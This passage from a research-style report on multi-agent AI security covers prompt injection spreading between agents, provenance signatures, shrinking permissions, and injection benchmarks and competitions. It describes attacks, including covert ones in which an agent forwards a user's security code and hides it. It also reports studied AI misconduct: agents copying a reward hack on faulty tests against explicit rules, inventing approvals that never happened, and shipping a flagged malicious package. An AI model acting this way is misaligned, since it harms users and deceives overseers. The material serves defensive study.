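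3. It delegates a task through A2A to a second agent, which inherits the first agent's trust.
4. The second agent negotiates with an outside service in the first agent's name.

*Protocol Pivoting*, a preprint from May 2026, also describes movement in the opposite direction, in which a malicious agent impersonates a legitimate one and gains influence over MCP tools. It presents the four steps as a pattern for further analysis and reports no test of the whole chain. Mohiuddin's scanner detected request forgery in test servers built to contain it. The flaw also existed in deployed software, but movement from agent to agent remained only a possibility. The experiments by Triedman and colleagues are better evidence that such movement works.

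### Provenance labels and signatures

The orchestrator could have questioned the new guest if the summary had recorded that the request came from a stranger. A provenance label preserves this information through each hand-off. Lee and Tiwari tested a simple version in which software labeled each message as coming from another agent, so that the recipient would not mistake it for the user's. Combined with other safeguards, the label considerably reduced the spread of their self-copying text.

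Paul and Nandy added a cryptographic signature to messages, which lets the recipient confirm who sent a message and that nobody has changed it since. Their provenance record listed the agent that wrote the message, the task behind it and the earlier contributors. The table shows the attack success rates they reported for this defence and three others.

| Defence | User input | Tool results | Messages between agents | Orchestrator's decisions |
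|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages with provenance | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Checks at every boundary | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tools limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Monitoring of message traffic | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

The researchers report that the overall rate fell from 31.2% to 4.2%, although the last row gives an average of about 3.2% across the 14 attacks. They used a fixed set of attack texts, so an attacker who adapted to the defences might succeed more often.

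The fall from 31% to 2.8% for signed messages is puzzling. A signature stops an outsider from forging a message, but Alice's inbox agent wrote the misleading summary itself, and its software would have signed it. Signatures can't explain the result if the attacks came from genuine agents that had been misled. The record of earlier contributors might explain it if the recipient used that record to reject anything based on an outside document, but the researchers didn't test the signatures and the record separately.

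Safin and colleagues tested signatures and permission checks separately. To represent an agent under the attacker's control, they replaced the Validator with a script that approved everything. Without protection, every unsafe task reached execution. They then gave the script the signing key and tried each defence. The unsafe tasks still reached execution with signatures alone, but none did with an independent check on whether the action was allowed.

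SC Media makes the same distinction in discussing the confused deputy. An identity check establishes who is making a request, but not whether anyone asked for the action. If the orchestrator signs an order to add a guest, the signature shows only that the order came from the orchestrator.

### Checks at each boundary

The independent check in that experiment used only the proposed action and the data it would affect, not the agents' explanations. One version of its rules came from the same labels the researchers used to grade the results, so its perfect score showed only that the software enforced its rules. The researchers repeated the test with a hand-written list of permitted actions, and again no unsafe task got through. However, the same group wrote both sets of rules, and a real organisation might find it harder to decide in advance what each task should allow.

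A check can also examine the message itself. Safin and colleagues placed another model, the Observer, between the Researcher and the Validator to remove any claim that someone had already approved the task. The share of safe tasks that the Validator blocked fell from 49% to 7%. But the Validator now approved 4% of the unsafe tasks, up from none, perhaps because the forged approval had made it more likely to block tasks. The permission check stopped all of these unsafe tasks, so security still depended on it.

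Paul and Nandy's boundary checks looked for instructions, enforced a maximum length and compared each message with the expected format. The checks cut attacks through tool results from 43% to 9.5% but had no effect on attacks through messages between agents. The researchers don't explain why. One possible reason is that an orchestrator's messages are supposed to contain instructions, so a classifier that looks for instructions can't distinguish a planted one from a normal task.

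### Permissions that shrink with delegation

Alice asked for changes to existing meetings, so the calendar agent did not need the power to invite guests. If permissions shrink with delegation, each agent can pass on only powers that it has for the current task, and each hand-off can remove some but never add any:

`allowed = what Alice granted ∩ what earlier agents passed on ∩ what this agent may do`

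The symbol ∩ means that an action must appear in every set. The calendar agent can normally invite guests, but Alice's request doesn't authorize it to, so the call fails whatever the summary contains. The software has to derive the limits from Alice's request before any agent reads her mail. If the orchestrator set the limits after reading the summary, the stranger's text could influence them.

A conference talk listed on Sessionize proposes such a design for chains of MCP servers. Each request carries its own permissions and a list of the callers, and every recipient checks both. The speaker describes a prototype and demonstrates the failures it is meant to prevent, but a working prototype does not show how many attacks the design stops.

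Paul and Nandy tested a simpler rule that gives each role a fixed set of tools. It blocked every attempt they observed to use a tool outside an agent's role, but attacks through tool results succeeded 34% of the time. This rule would not have protected Alice, because inviting guests is part of the calendar agent's normal role.

For code repositories, Lisichkin recommends a related measure, which is to give agents their own accounts with narrow permissions instead of a collaborator's account. Lisichkin also recommends that no agent be able to start a more powerful one without a control that an injection can't forge. In Google's repository, a comment from a trusted account could be forged because a stranger could get the triage agent to write one.

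### Structured messages

The inbox agent could also fill in a form instead of writing a summary. The form might have fields for the meeting, the new time and the sender, and software would reject anything else. Bob's change would fit, but there would be no field for the stranger's request to add a guest. This would protect Alice even if the inbox agent obeyed the stranger, as long as the form had no field for general notes.

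A form doesn't keep out false information, such as the rival's fake lunch time. The agents in Safin and colleagues' experiment already communicated through a shared record with fixed data types, but the compromised Validator's forged approval got through because an approval was a valid entry. Paul and Nandy included a format check among their boundary checks but did not report its effect separately, so their results don't show how much a strict format protects by itself.

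## Errors passed between agents without an attacker

Agents that work together can mislead each other even when nobody is attacking them. For example, one agent makes a guess, another treats it as a finding, and a third receives it as an instruction. Some remedies also work against attackers, but others help only with accidental errors.

### A meeting cancelled by mistake

Suppose Alice, who works in London, asks her assistant to check Thursday for clashes and deal with any it finds. Her calendar shows a meeting with Dana, a client, from 2 to 3 pm. Bob emailed that the budget review is at 2 pm on Thursday. Bob is in New York this week and means 2 pm there, which is 7 pm in London, so there is no clash.

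| Step | Who writes | What the text contains | What happens to the doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The scheduling agent, in its private reasoning | Bob gave no time zone, but he probably means London | The agent notes it |
| 2 | The scheduling agent, to the orchestrator | The budget review clashes with the client meeting | The report omits it, and the guess becomes a fact |
| 3 | The orchestrator, to the email agent | A task to cancel the client meeting because of a clash | The guess becomes an order |
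| 4 | The email agent, to Dana | An apology and a cancellation | Dana gives the time to someone else |

The scheduling agent made the original mistake, but it could not have cancelled anything because it had no email tool. At step 3, the orchestrator turned the report's doubtful inference into an order without asking how the scheduling agent had compared the two times. The email agent had even less information, because its task mentioned neither Bob nor a time zone.

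Now suppose that Bob never wrote, and a stranger's email contained a planted instruction to report a clash at 2 pm. If the scheduling agent obeys, the orchestrator can send the email agent exactly the same task. The email agent sees only that task, so it is equally likely to cancel the meeting in both cases. A filter that reads only the task can't distinguish the attack from the honest mistake either, so it will block both or allow both. Telling them apart requires information from outside the task, such as Bob's email or a record of where the claim came from.

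Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations. In one legal task, an agent reported that it had not received an expert's report, although another agent, which it never contacted, had the file. An outsider investigating afterwards could not tell this false statement from deliberate deception without logs of what each agent had done.

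### How hand-offs go wrong

The scheduling agent's report dropped a qualification. This happens easily because a hand-off usually contains the agent's decision but not the alternatives it considered, as Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*. An agent that is 51% sure Bob means London time can send the same report as one that is 99% sure. In their experiments, every model tested was less overconfident when it received a signal of the earlier agent's uncertainty. But an uncertainty score alone would not show the orchestrator that it should ask Bob for his time zone. Shi and colleagues propose passing on part of the model's internal state, which would preserve more detail but be harder for people to inspect. In Alice's case, a sentence in the report saying that Bob hadn't given a time zone would probably have been enough.

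Limits on a task can disappear in the same way. Shekkizhar and colleagues found agents that delegated work without passing on the price ceiling or approval requirement their principal had set.

Some agents report results that don't exist. In a contract negotiation, one agent reported terms as "Approved and filed", but the lead agent found no record of the approval. Another agent logged that a request was pending because a tool had not issued the records, but the agent had not yet called the tool. A recipient can't correct an invented result by checking its source, as it could with a misread email, because no source exists.

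Two agents can also give contradictory instructions. Suppose two of Alice's agents have equal rank, and one tells the email agent to confirm the meeting with Dana just as the other tells it to cancel. If the email agent follows the rule that a later instruction replaces an earlier one of the same rank, the outcome depends on which message arrives last. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) lists 33 descriptions of failures in which agents did not clarify conflicting constraints, most often in a meeting puzzle. In a software release that Shekkizhar and colleagues staged, one agent said to block a malicious package, but its message could not stop the release, and the agent in charge shipped the package anyway.

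An agent that checks another agent's work may rely on the same assumption. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, built a team of four agents to write financial reports and altered 346 figures in the first agent's output. In their illustration, the first agent gives Boeing's costs as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The second calculates an 8.3% rise from the wrong figure, and the third attributes the rise to supply problems. The fourth, which has never seen the company's accounts, approves the report because it is consistent. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to find suspicious claims, it caught 72% of the altered figures in the first agent's output but only 51% in the final report.

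### How researchers classified the failures

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known classification of failures in multi-agent systems. Expert annotators read transcripts from seven popular frameworks and sorted the failures into 14 types under three headings: flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor verification. The annotators' agreement was 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model then applied the types to a larger collection of 1,642 transcripts.

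Agents that proceeded on a wrong assumption instead of asking accounted for 6.8% of the failures, and incorrect verification accounted for 9.1%. Many verifiers made only superficial checks, such as whether a program compiled. Adding a check against the overall goal improved results. Agents that withheld information accounted for only 0.85%, though this may be an undercount because doubts that an agent never wrote down don't appear in a transcript.

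Cemri and colleagues studied agents working towards a shared goal. Shekkizhar and colleagues extended the approach to agents acting for different principals and found 20 types of failure. Some agents repeated a calculation, but the researchers found none that went back to a source on its own initiative to check another agent's factual claim. One agent accepted website text that another had quoted and reported "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of the sites. The labelling was partly automated, so the researchers may have missed exceptions, but agents can't be relied on to make such checks unprompted.

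In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) compared 3,211 debates between agents that ended in a wrong answer with 500 that ended in a right one. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%. Agents kept to a mistaken view of the problem in 60% of the failed debates and 8% of the successful ones. They agreed too early in 71% of the failed debates and 20% of the successful ones. The first mistake therefore mattered less than whether any agent corrected it. The study used open models, some of them small, so stronger agents may correct each other more often.

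### How the arrangement of agents affects errors

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and MIT, compared a single agent with four ways of arranging a team of agents. It covered 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, with the same tools and a matched computing budget. The tasks ranged from financial analysis to planning in Minecraft.

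| Arrangement | Who exchanges messages | Error amplification | Numerical drift | Coordination failures | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Nobody | 1.0 | 20.9–24.1% | None | 46.6% |
| Independent | Nobody; software joins the answers together | 17.2 | 23.2% | 0% | 37.0% |
| Decentralised | All the agents, with each other | 7.8 | 18.3% | 3.2% | 47.7% |
| Centralised | Each agent, with an orchestrator | 4.4 | 18.3% | 1.8% | 46.3% |
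| Hybrid | Each agent, with an orchestrator and some others | 5.1 | 26.4% | 12.4% | 45.2% |

Numerical drift means errors that build up through rounding or unit conversion, and the time-zone mistake is similar. An orchestrator that compared the agents' reasoning caught some of these errors. To catch the time-zone mistake, Alice's orchestrator would have needed to make the same comparison instead of passing the report on as a task.

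The factor of 17.2 is easy to misread. It estimates, from the text the agents produced, how much extra work coordination failures caused. It doesn't mean that independent agents failed 17 times as many tasks. The ratio of failure rates is much smaller:

`failures with independent agents / failures with one agent = (1 − 0.370) / (1 − 0.466) ≈ 1.18`

Kim and colleagues give a range of about 1.1 to 1.3 for this ratio, although the average success rates in the table put the centralised and decentralised teams close to 1. The independent agents never read each other's work, so they could not have misled each other. Their factor is high because no one was there to correct a mistake. Once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams, such as efficiency, the amplification factor did not significantly predict performance.

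The task often mattered more than how the agents were organised. Centralised teams did 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents could research different questions in parallel, but 50% worse on the Minecraft tasks, where each step depended on the one before.

### Cheating without a command

An agent can also influence another without giving it an order or a false fact. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it wrote code to fit the faulty test. The study included 17 experiments and 20,111 agents, with each agent counted once per round it worked.

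Agents based on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. Vaid then put them in teams where they could read each other's earlier submissions, each labeled to show whether the automatic tests had accepted the code. Of the agents that saw a cheating submission labeled as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

That comparison may exaggerate the effect, because the agents saw whatever their teammates had written, and some problems may have prompted more cheating than others. Vaid therefore also planted the records, and one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%. The starting rate was probably high because the agents had read a sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. In another experiment, that sentence alone led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat.

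The record contained no instruction to cheat, so this isn't prompt injection. But the agents broke their principal's explicit rule because of text that had no authority over them. Vaid suggests that agents treat the "accepted" label as permission, and copying did fall from 96% to 68% when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But agents can also learn a working method from the record, which would explain why most still copied the cheat. In a further experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

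Vaid also planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours and none of the code was labelled. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the next problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The influence also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results don't show how often cheating spreads between agents in ordinary work.

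### Remedies for errors and attacks

Asking Alice before cancelling a meeting would help whether the false clash came from a mistake or a stranger. The request has to show both the action and the reason for it. If it mentions Bob's 2 pm review and the assumption about London, Alice can correct the error, but a bare request to resolve a clash gives her little reason to refuse. Too many requests would also make her careless. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a workflow with five agents can require five approvals for one operation, although they did not measure the effect. Reserving confirmation for actions that are hard to undo therefore makes sense.

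Recording the source of each claim can expose a stranger's request, and it also helps with honest mistakes. A note that the clash is based on Bob's email and an assumed time zone would show the orchestrator what to check. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built software that traces claims through agents' messages and intervenes when a false one spreads. It was designed for errors that arise within the team or are planted by an attacker, and it kept false claims out of the final result in at least 89% of runs.

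A record helps only if somebody uses it. The agents that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied did not go back to sources unprompted, so the software has to require the check, preferably early. In Singh and Pawar's experiment, 60.7% of the altered figures survived with no checks, 58.4% with a check at the end and 16.2% with a check after each hand-off. This comparison is biased towards early checks, because no agent came after the final check to make corrections. All the checks could also compare the figures with correct ones, which a real assistant may not have. Still, the first check caught 75.4% of the errors and all three caught 76.9%, so nearly all the benefit came from checking before the second agent used the figures.

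Having a second agent reread the original text works better against errors than against attacks. The second agent might notice that Bob gave no time zone. But if the email contains a planted instruction, the second agent is exposed to it too.

A majority vote among agents that read the same text favours a planted instruction that works in most runs, and it may not even correct an honest mistake. Suppose an email is ambiguous enough to mislead every agent with probability c. Otherwise, each agent makes its own independent mistake with probability q. The majority of three agents is then wrong with this probability:

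`P(majority wrong) = c + (1 − c)(3q² − 2q³)`

If c and q are both 5%, one agent is wrong 9.75% of the time and the majority 5.7%. Adding agents can't bring the rate below 5%, because they share the same ambiguity.

Pitre and colleagues found that increasing a debating team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. On two sets of questions that required several facts, letting the agents look up evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Checking Bob's calendar would help Alice more than getting six more opinions about his email. It would also expose a scheduling conflict invented by a stranger, provided the stranger couldn't write to that calendar.

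## How often attacks succeed

In tests published in 2026, attack success rates range from zero to more than 90%. The best models of late 2026 resist most planted instructions, but the attack success rate for the same model can be 0% in one test and 10% in another, because the tests use different attacks and tasks and allow different numbers of attempts. The chance that a particular user's assistant will be turned against them this year also depends on how many people try, and there is much less evidence about that.

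### How a test works

AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, is a widely used test. It simulates an office, a bank, a chat service and a travel service. In the office, the agent has a mailbox, a calendar and a file store. One user task there is to list the other guests at a networking event, and one injected task is to forward an email that contains a Facebook security code. A test that combines them runs roughly as follows:

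1. The test software fills the mailbox, calendar and file store with invented content.
2. It plants the injected task in text that the agent has to read, such as the description of the event.
3. The agent receives the user task and runs until it ends its turn.
4. The software checks whether the agent's answer lists the right guests.
5. It separately checks whether the mailbox has sent the code to the attacker's address.

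| | The attacker gets the code | The attacker gets nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The answer lists the right guests | The attack succeeds, and the user may suspect nothing | The result the user wants |
| The answer is wrong or missing | The attack succeeds and the user's task fails | The agent is safe but useless |

Suppose an attacker hides instructions in a user's calendar that tell an agent to send the attacker a code from the user's email. The attack success rate is the share of tests in which the attacker gets the code, whether or not the agent completes the user's task. Researchers also need to measure the share of user tasks that the agent completes, because an agent that refused to open the calendar would have an attack success rate of zero. A weak model can also look secure because it fails to find the email with the code.

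The measured success rate also depends on what counts as a success. In this AgentDojo test, an attack fails if the agent obeys the planted instruction but forwards the wrong email. That is closer to measuring harm than the check Ye and colleagues used in their test of forged reasoning, which measured obedience by counting an attack as successful even if the upload failed.

*Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) uses a version of AgentDojo with 949 combinations of a user task and an injected task. The simulated office accounts for 560 of them, because AgentDojo pairs each of the office's 40 user tasks with each of its 14 injected tasks. An overall average therefore depends mostly on the office results. It also rests on less evidence than 949 separate attacks would provide, because the benchmark repeats the same few injected tasks.

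In InjecAgent, another test from 2024, Zhan and colleagues ran 1,054 cases on 30 earlier agents. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks on an agent that used GPT-4 succeeded in about one case in four, and more often when the planted text reinforced the instruction.

### Attacks that the user does not notice

An attack success rate treats two rather different experiences as the same. Suppose the assistant forwards the security code and then tells Alice, "The other guests are John and Sarah, and I have forwarded the email you mentioned." She can change her password at once. If it mentions only the guests, she has no reason to. Lee and colleagues call the first kind of success overt and the second covert, and count them separately:

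`attack success rate = overt success rate + covert success rate`

Lee and colleagues examined 2,087 successful attacks to see what separated overt attacks from covert ones. In 71% of the overt cases, the agent carried out the injected task last and went straight to its final answer. In 68% of the covert cases, it returned to the user's task before answering. They explain that these agents' final answers tend to describe whatever the agent did most recently. This accounts for most cases but not all, since about a third of the covert attacks also ended with the injected task.

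An attacker can exploit the pattern by steering the agent back to the user's task. Lee and colleagues built an attack that does this, and on four models its covert success rate was 3.8 to 12 percentage points higher than that of the strongest existing attack. It still had the highest rate under each of the five defences they tested. The models included Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were old by the time the results appeared, so the effect may be larger or smaller on current models.

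The researchers used GPT-4o to classify whether each final answer revealed the attack, and compared its classifications with those of a second model and of people. The classifications cover only the final answer, which the user sees after the code has been sent. A user who watched the tool calls or later opened the "sent" folder could still discover a covert attack, and a user who skims may miss an overt one.

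### What current models score

*FrontierBreach*, by the security company PromptArmor, compares many of the models in use in late 2026. PromptArmor took professional tasks from an existing collection called GDPval, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, and added attacks modelled on ones its researchers had discovered. The attackers' goals include stealing data, installing ransomware and tampering with systems. The table shows ten of the 22 models on the leaderboard, all of which ran at medium effort.

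| Model | Attack success rate | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 31.4% | ±6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

The leaderboard does not include Claude Mythos 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship. It does include Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Mythos 5.2 would therefore probably score about the same as Fable, or somewhat worse if Fable's safeguards stopped some of the attacks that involve hacking.

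A newer version of a model can be easier to attack than the one before it. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell for more attacks than Kimi K3, by a margin too large to put down to chance, although Grok improved a great deal between versions 4.5 and 4.7. A company that switches to the latest version of a model should test its resistance again.

The differences at the top of the table are small. Every percentage on the leaderboard corresponds to a whole number of successful attacks out of 210, so Gemini 4 Carbon's 2.4% is probably five and Claude Fable 5.2's 10% is 21. PromptArmor notes "k=5", which would fit 42 tests run five times each. If so, the true margins of error may be wider than the stated ones, because five runs of the same attack on the same model tend to have similar results. The results are good evidence that Gemini 4 Carbon resisted these attacks better than Claude Fable 5.2, but not that it beat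 Gemini 4 Argon.

PromptArmor has a commercial interest in showing that agents are vulnerable. It advertises the test as having the highest attack success rates on leading models, so it had a strong incentive to choose attacks that work. The rates are therefore more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often an ordinary planted email would succeed.

### What the companies report

Developers publish their own results in system cards, which describe a model's pre-release tests. Anthropic's cards are the most detailed on injection. The figures below come from coverage of those cards in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a later Decoder article on Opus 5, VentureBeat and Digital Applied (2026).

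| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's benchmark | 1 | 4.7% |
| | | 10 | 33.6% |
| | | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | One type of agent, safeguards off | 1 | 17.8% |
| | | 200 | 78.6% |
| | The same, safeguards on | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, with attacks that adapt | 200 | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's benchmark of indirect injections | 15 | 2.0% |

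The success rate against Opus 4.5 rises from 4.7% with one attempt to 63% with 100, so either figure alone would be misleading. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, the rate after 100 attempts would be 99%. The actual rate is lower apparently because attacks never succeeded in some scenarios and succeeded quickly in others.

Anthropic adds safeguards, such as filters, around Opus 4.6. When attackers were allowed 200 attempts, these safeguards cut the success rate by about a quarter, but it stayed above half.

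Attacks succeeded much less often in the later results. On Gray Swan's benchmark of indirect injections, the success rate after 15 attempts was 5.5% for Opus 4.8, from May 2026, and 2.0% for Opus 5, from July. In the coding test, the rate was 0.41% for Fable 5 and 2.09% for Opus 4.8. The meaning of such a figure depends on whether it is a share of scenarios or of attempts. If 0.41% is a share of scenarios, attacks succeeded in almost none of them, but if it is a share of attempts, with 200 attempts in each scenario, they succeeded an average of 0.8 times per scenario.

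Opus 5 also had a perfect score in one test. The Decoder reports that no attack on its browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. Zero successes do not prove that the true rate is zero. If each scenario had the same independent probability p of falling to the attacker, the chance of none falling would be (1 − p)^129, and this drops below 5% only when p exceeds about 2.3%:

`largest plausible rate ≈ 3 / 129 ≈ 2.3%`

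That is still a low upper limit for attacks of the kind tested. The Decoder describes the result as one for Anthropic's own software, so safeguards around the model may partly explain it. PromptArmor's attacks succeeded against the same model 10% of the time. Edelman and colleagues' attacks succeeded even more often, though Opus 5 carried out the same malicious tasks about as often when the user asked for them.

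OpenAI reports the percentage of attacks resisted instead of the percentage that succeeded. According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, so the attack success rates were 0.01% and 2.87%. Its predecessor also resisted attacks typed into the chat better than those that arrived through tools, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The indirect score is the one that matters for Alice, because strangers reach her assistant through its tools.

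Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures can't be compared directly because the companies tested different things. VentureBeat compared what developers had disclosed by the spring of 2026. Anthropic reported a 31.5% attack success rate against Opus 4.8's browser agent with its safeguards off. OpenAI tested known attacks on GPT-5.5's connections to other services and gave the model a robustness score of 0.963, which means that 3.7% of attacks worked. Google had published no injection results for Gemini 3 in the documents that VentureBeat compared.

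A fairer comparison would run the same attacks on every model and change one thing at a time. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) proposes such a method, which uses adaptive attacks and is based on a study of 14 models.

### Competitions

Companies also test agents by paying the public to attack them. Gray Swan, a security company, ran a three-week competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models. The 41 scenarios involved email assistants, shopping bots, smart-home controllers, coding agents and agents that operate a computer. An attack counted only if it made the agent do something harmful and hide it from the user, which Lee and colleagues would call a covert success.

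The contestants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. Their success rate was lowest against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%, and highest against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. If the attempts were spread evenly across the models, about 100 attacks succeeded even against Opus 4.5. Gray Swan also found that people kept breaking the models at a roughly constant rate until the end of the contest. If the models had only a few weaknesses, the contestants would probably have run out of new ones to find.

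Opus 4.5's rate of 0.5% in the competition is about a tenth of its single-attempt rate on Gray Swan's benchmark. The benchmark used attacks that The Decoder describes as "very strong", while the competition counted every attempt, including contestants' early failures.

*Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a larger competition in which people made more than 2 million attempts over a month to get agents to break their developers' policies. About 60,000 attempts succeeded, again about 3%, and every agent was broken. Between 15% and 50% of attacks transferred to other models, depending on the model. The speaker concludes that an injection found in the wild "probably affects your agent deployment as well", but at those rates a single attack would fail on a different model more often than it succeeded. An attacker with a dozen attacks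 would have good odds of at least one working.

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a challenge in which 839 participants wrote emails to a simulated assistant and tried to make it call a tool without authorisation. Versions of the assistant differed in their models, defences and ways of retrieving mail. In some versions, participants first had to get the assistant to retrieve their email from the mailbox, the same obstacle that Aim Security's researchers overcame in EchoLeak. Other researchers can now test defences against the 208,095 different submissions, but only for a limited time, because developers can train models on them.

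### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

A fixed set of attacks becomes easier for models to resist over time, because developers see the published attacks and later models may memorise them. PromptArmor criticises older benchmarks for this, saying their attacks no longer work on leading models. A low attack success rate on such a benchmark is good evidence that the old attacks have stopped working, but weak evidence about new ones.

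In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-examined twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero for most of them. By adapting their attacks to each defence, the researchers got past all twelve, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most.

The original figures could have been accurate for the attacks the designers tried, but they did not generalize to other attacks. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed the same kind of problem in a newer model.

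Adaptive tests tend to overstate how often real attacks succeed, because the attacker may know the assistant's instructions, see its every response and try again within seconds. A criminal who attacks by email usually gets no reply from the assistant and can't tell why an attempt failed. The success rate in an adaptive test is therefore closer to what a determined attacker with a private copy of the assistant could achieve, while the rate in a fixed test is closer to what happens when somebody sends out a known attack in bulk. A company that protects valuable data should plan for the adaptive rate.

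### Attacks in the wild

Injections are much rarer on the web than in tests, where every relevant document contains one. Researchers scanned 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page for every 100,000 addresses. Most of the injections came from a few templates, so there were probably far fewer authors than injections.

To see how the two kinds of figure combine, suppose Alice's assistant reads 1,000 random pages a month and obeys 2% of the injections it meets:

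`expected successes per month = 1,000 × (1 / 100,000) × 0.02 = 0.0002`

That is one success in 5,000 months, or about 400 years. But Alice's assistant reads pages that a search engine returns or that other people send her, rather than random ones, and an attacker can target both routes. A controller who receives a fraudulent invoice with hidden instructions, as in the October 2026 emails, faces a risk that can't be estimated from the average web page. The calculation also ignores the purpose of the injections, many of which may ask for something the assistant can't do or something too trivial for Alice to care about.

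Google reported in April 2026 that malicious injections on the web had risen by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The figure measures growth in planted text, not in successful attacks, and injections would still be rare if they had started from a very low level. Google has commercial reasons both to overstate and to understate the threat, since it sells security products and also wants people to trust its AI assistants.

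*Adversarial deception* (2026) describes injections found by Cloudflare, which runs other companies' web software on its servers and sells them security services. In March 2026, Cloudflare's threat researchers identified scripts on its platform that contained instructions meant to make its AI detection systems overlook malicious code. The aim was to evade a security tool, not to take over anyone's assistant, and the same was true of most of the injections that Scholten and Filar saw in criminal emails. Cloudflare's researchers then added such instructions to code themselves and measured the effect on several models. Those results belong with the tests, not the counts.

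All these figures count planted text, because scanners can find it without a record of who has read it. Counting victims is much harder. If an agent forwards a security code but tells its user only about the guest list, the user doesn't know there is anything to report, and the company that runs the agent sees what looks like an ordinary email. Reports of harm will therefore miss some successful attacks, especially covert ones.

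## Defences and what they cost

Developers can use training, marked text and filters to make a model less likely to obey a planted instruction, but a new attack may still work. They can also use fixed plans, trust labels and revoked tools to limit what the agent is able to do if the model obeys. These limits can rule out some attacks whatever the model does, but they also rule out some of the tasks people want agents to do.

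### Training on an order of authority

In 2024, Wallace and other researchers at OpenAI described how to train a model to follow an "instruction hierarchy", an early form of the company's chain of command. They used examples in which instructions of different rank conflicted, and trained the model to follow the higher-ranked one.

SecAlign, a later method, trains the model on pairs of answers to the same poisoned prompt. One answer follows the user's request, the other follows the planted instruction, and the model learns to prefer the first (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026, *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*). Developers don't have to rebuild the agent around the model, but they do have to retrain the model, which most companies that rent one from OpenAI or Anthropic can't do.

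Training changes how likely a model is to obey injected instructions, but doesn't make obedience impossible. It can also have side effects. In the paired-email test, a SecAlign model sent more unrequested mail than the same model without the training. Attackers who adapt can also get past it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which adaptive attacks beat a combination of instruction-hierarchy training and a related method every time.

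### Marking and filtering

A developer who can't retrain the model can change what it reads. In spotlighting, software marks all outside text, for instance by putting an unusual character between the words, and the system prompt tells the model not to obey marked text. Alice's assistant can still read Bob's email and find the time of the lunch. But the defence works only if the model follows that instruction. Dongol proved that no marking scheme gives a guarantee on its own, because a model that can read marked text could also obey it. The proof concerns the worst possible model, so it doesn't show how often real models ignore the marks.

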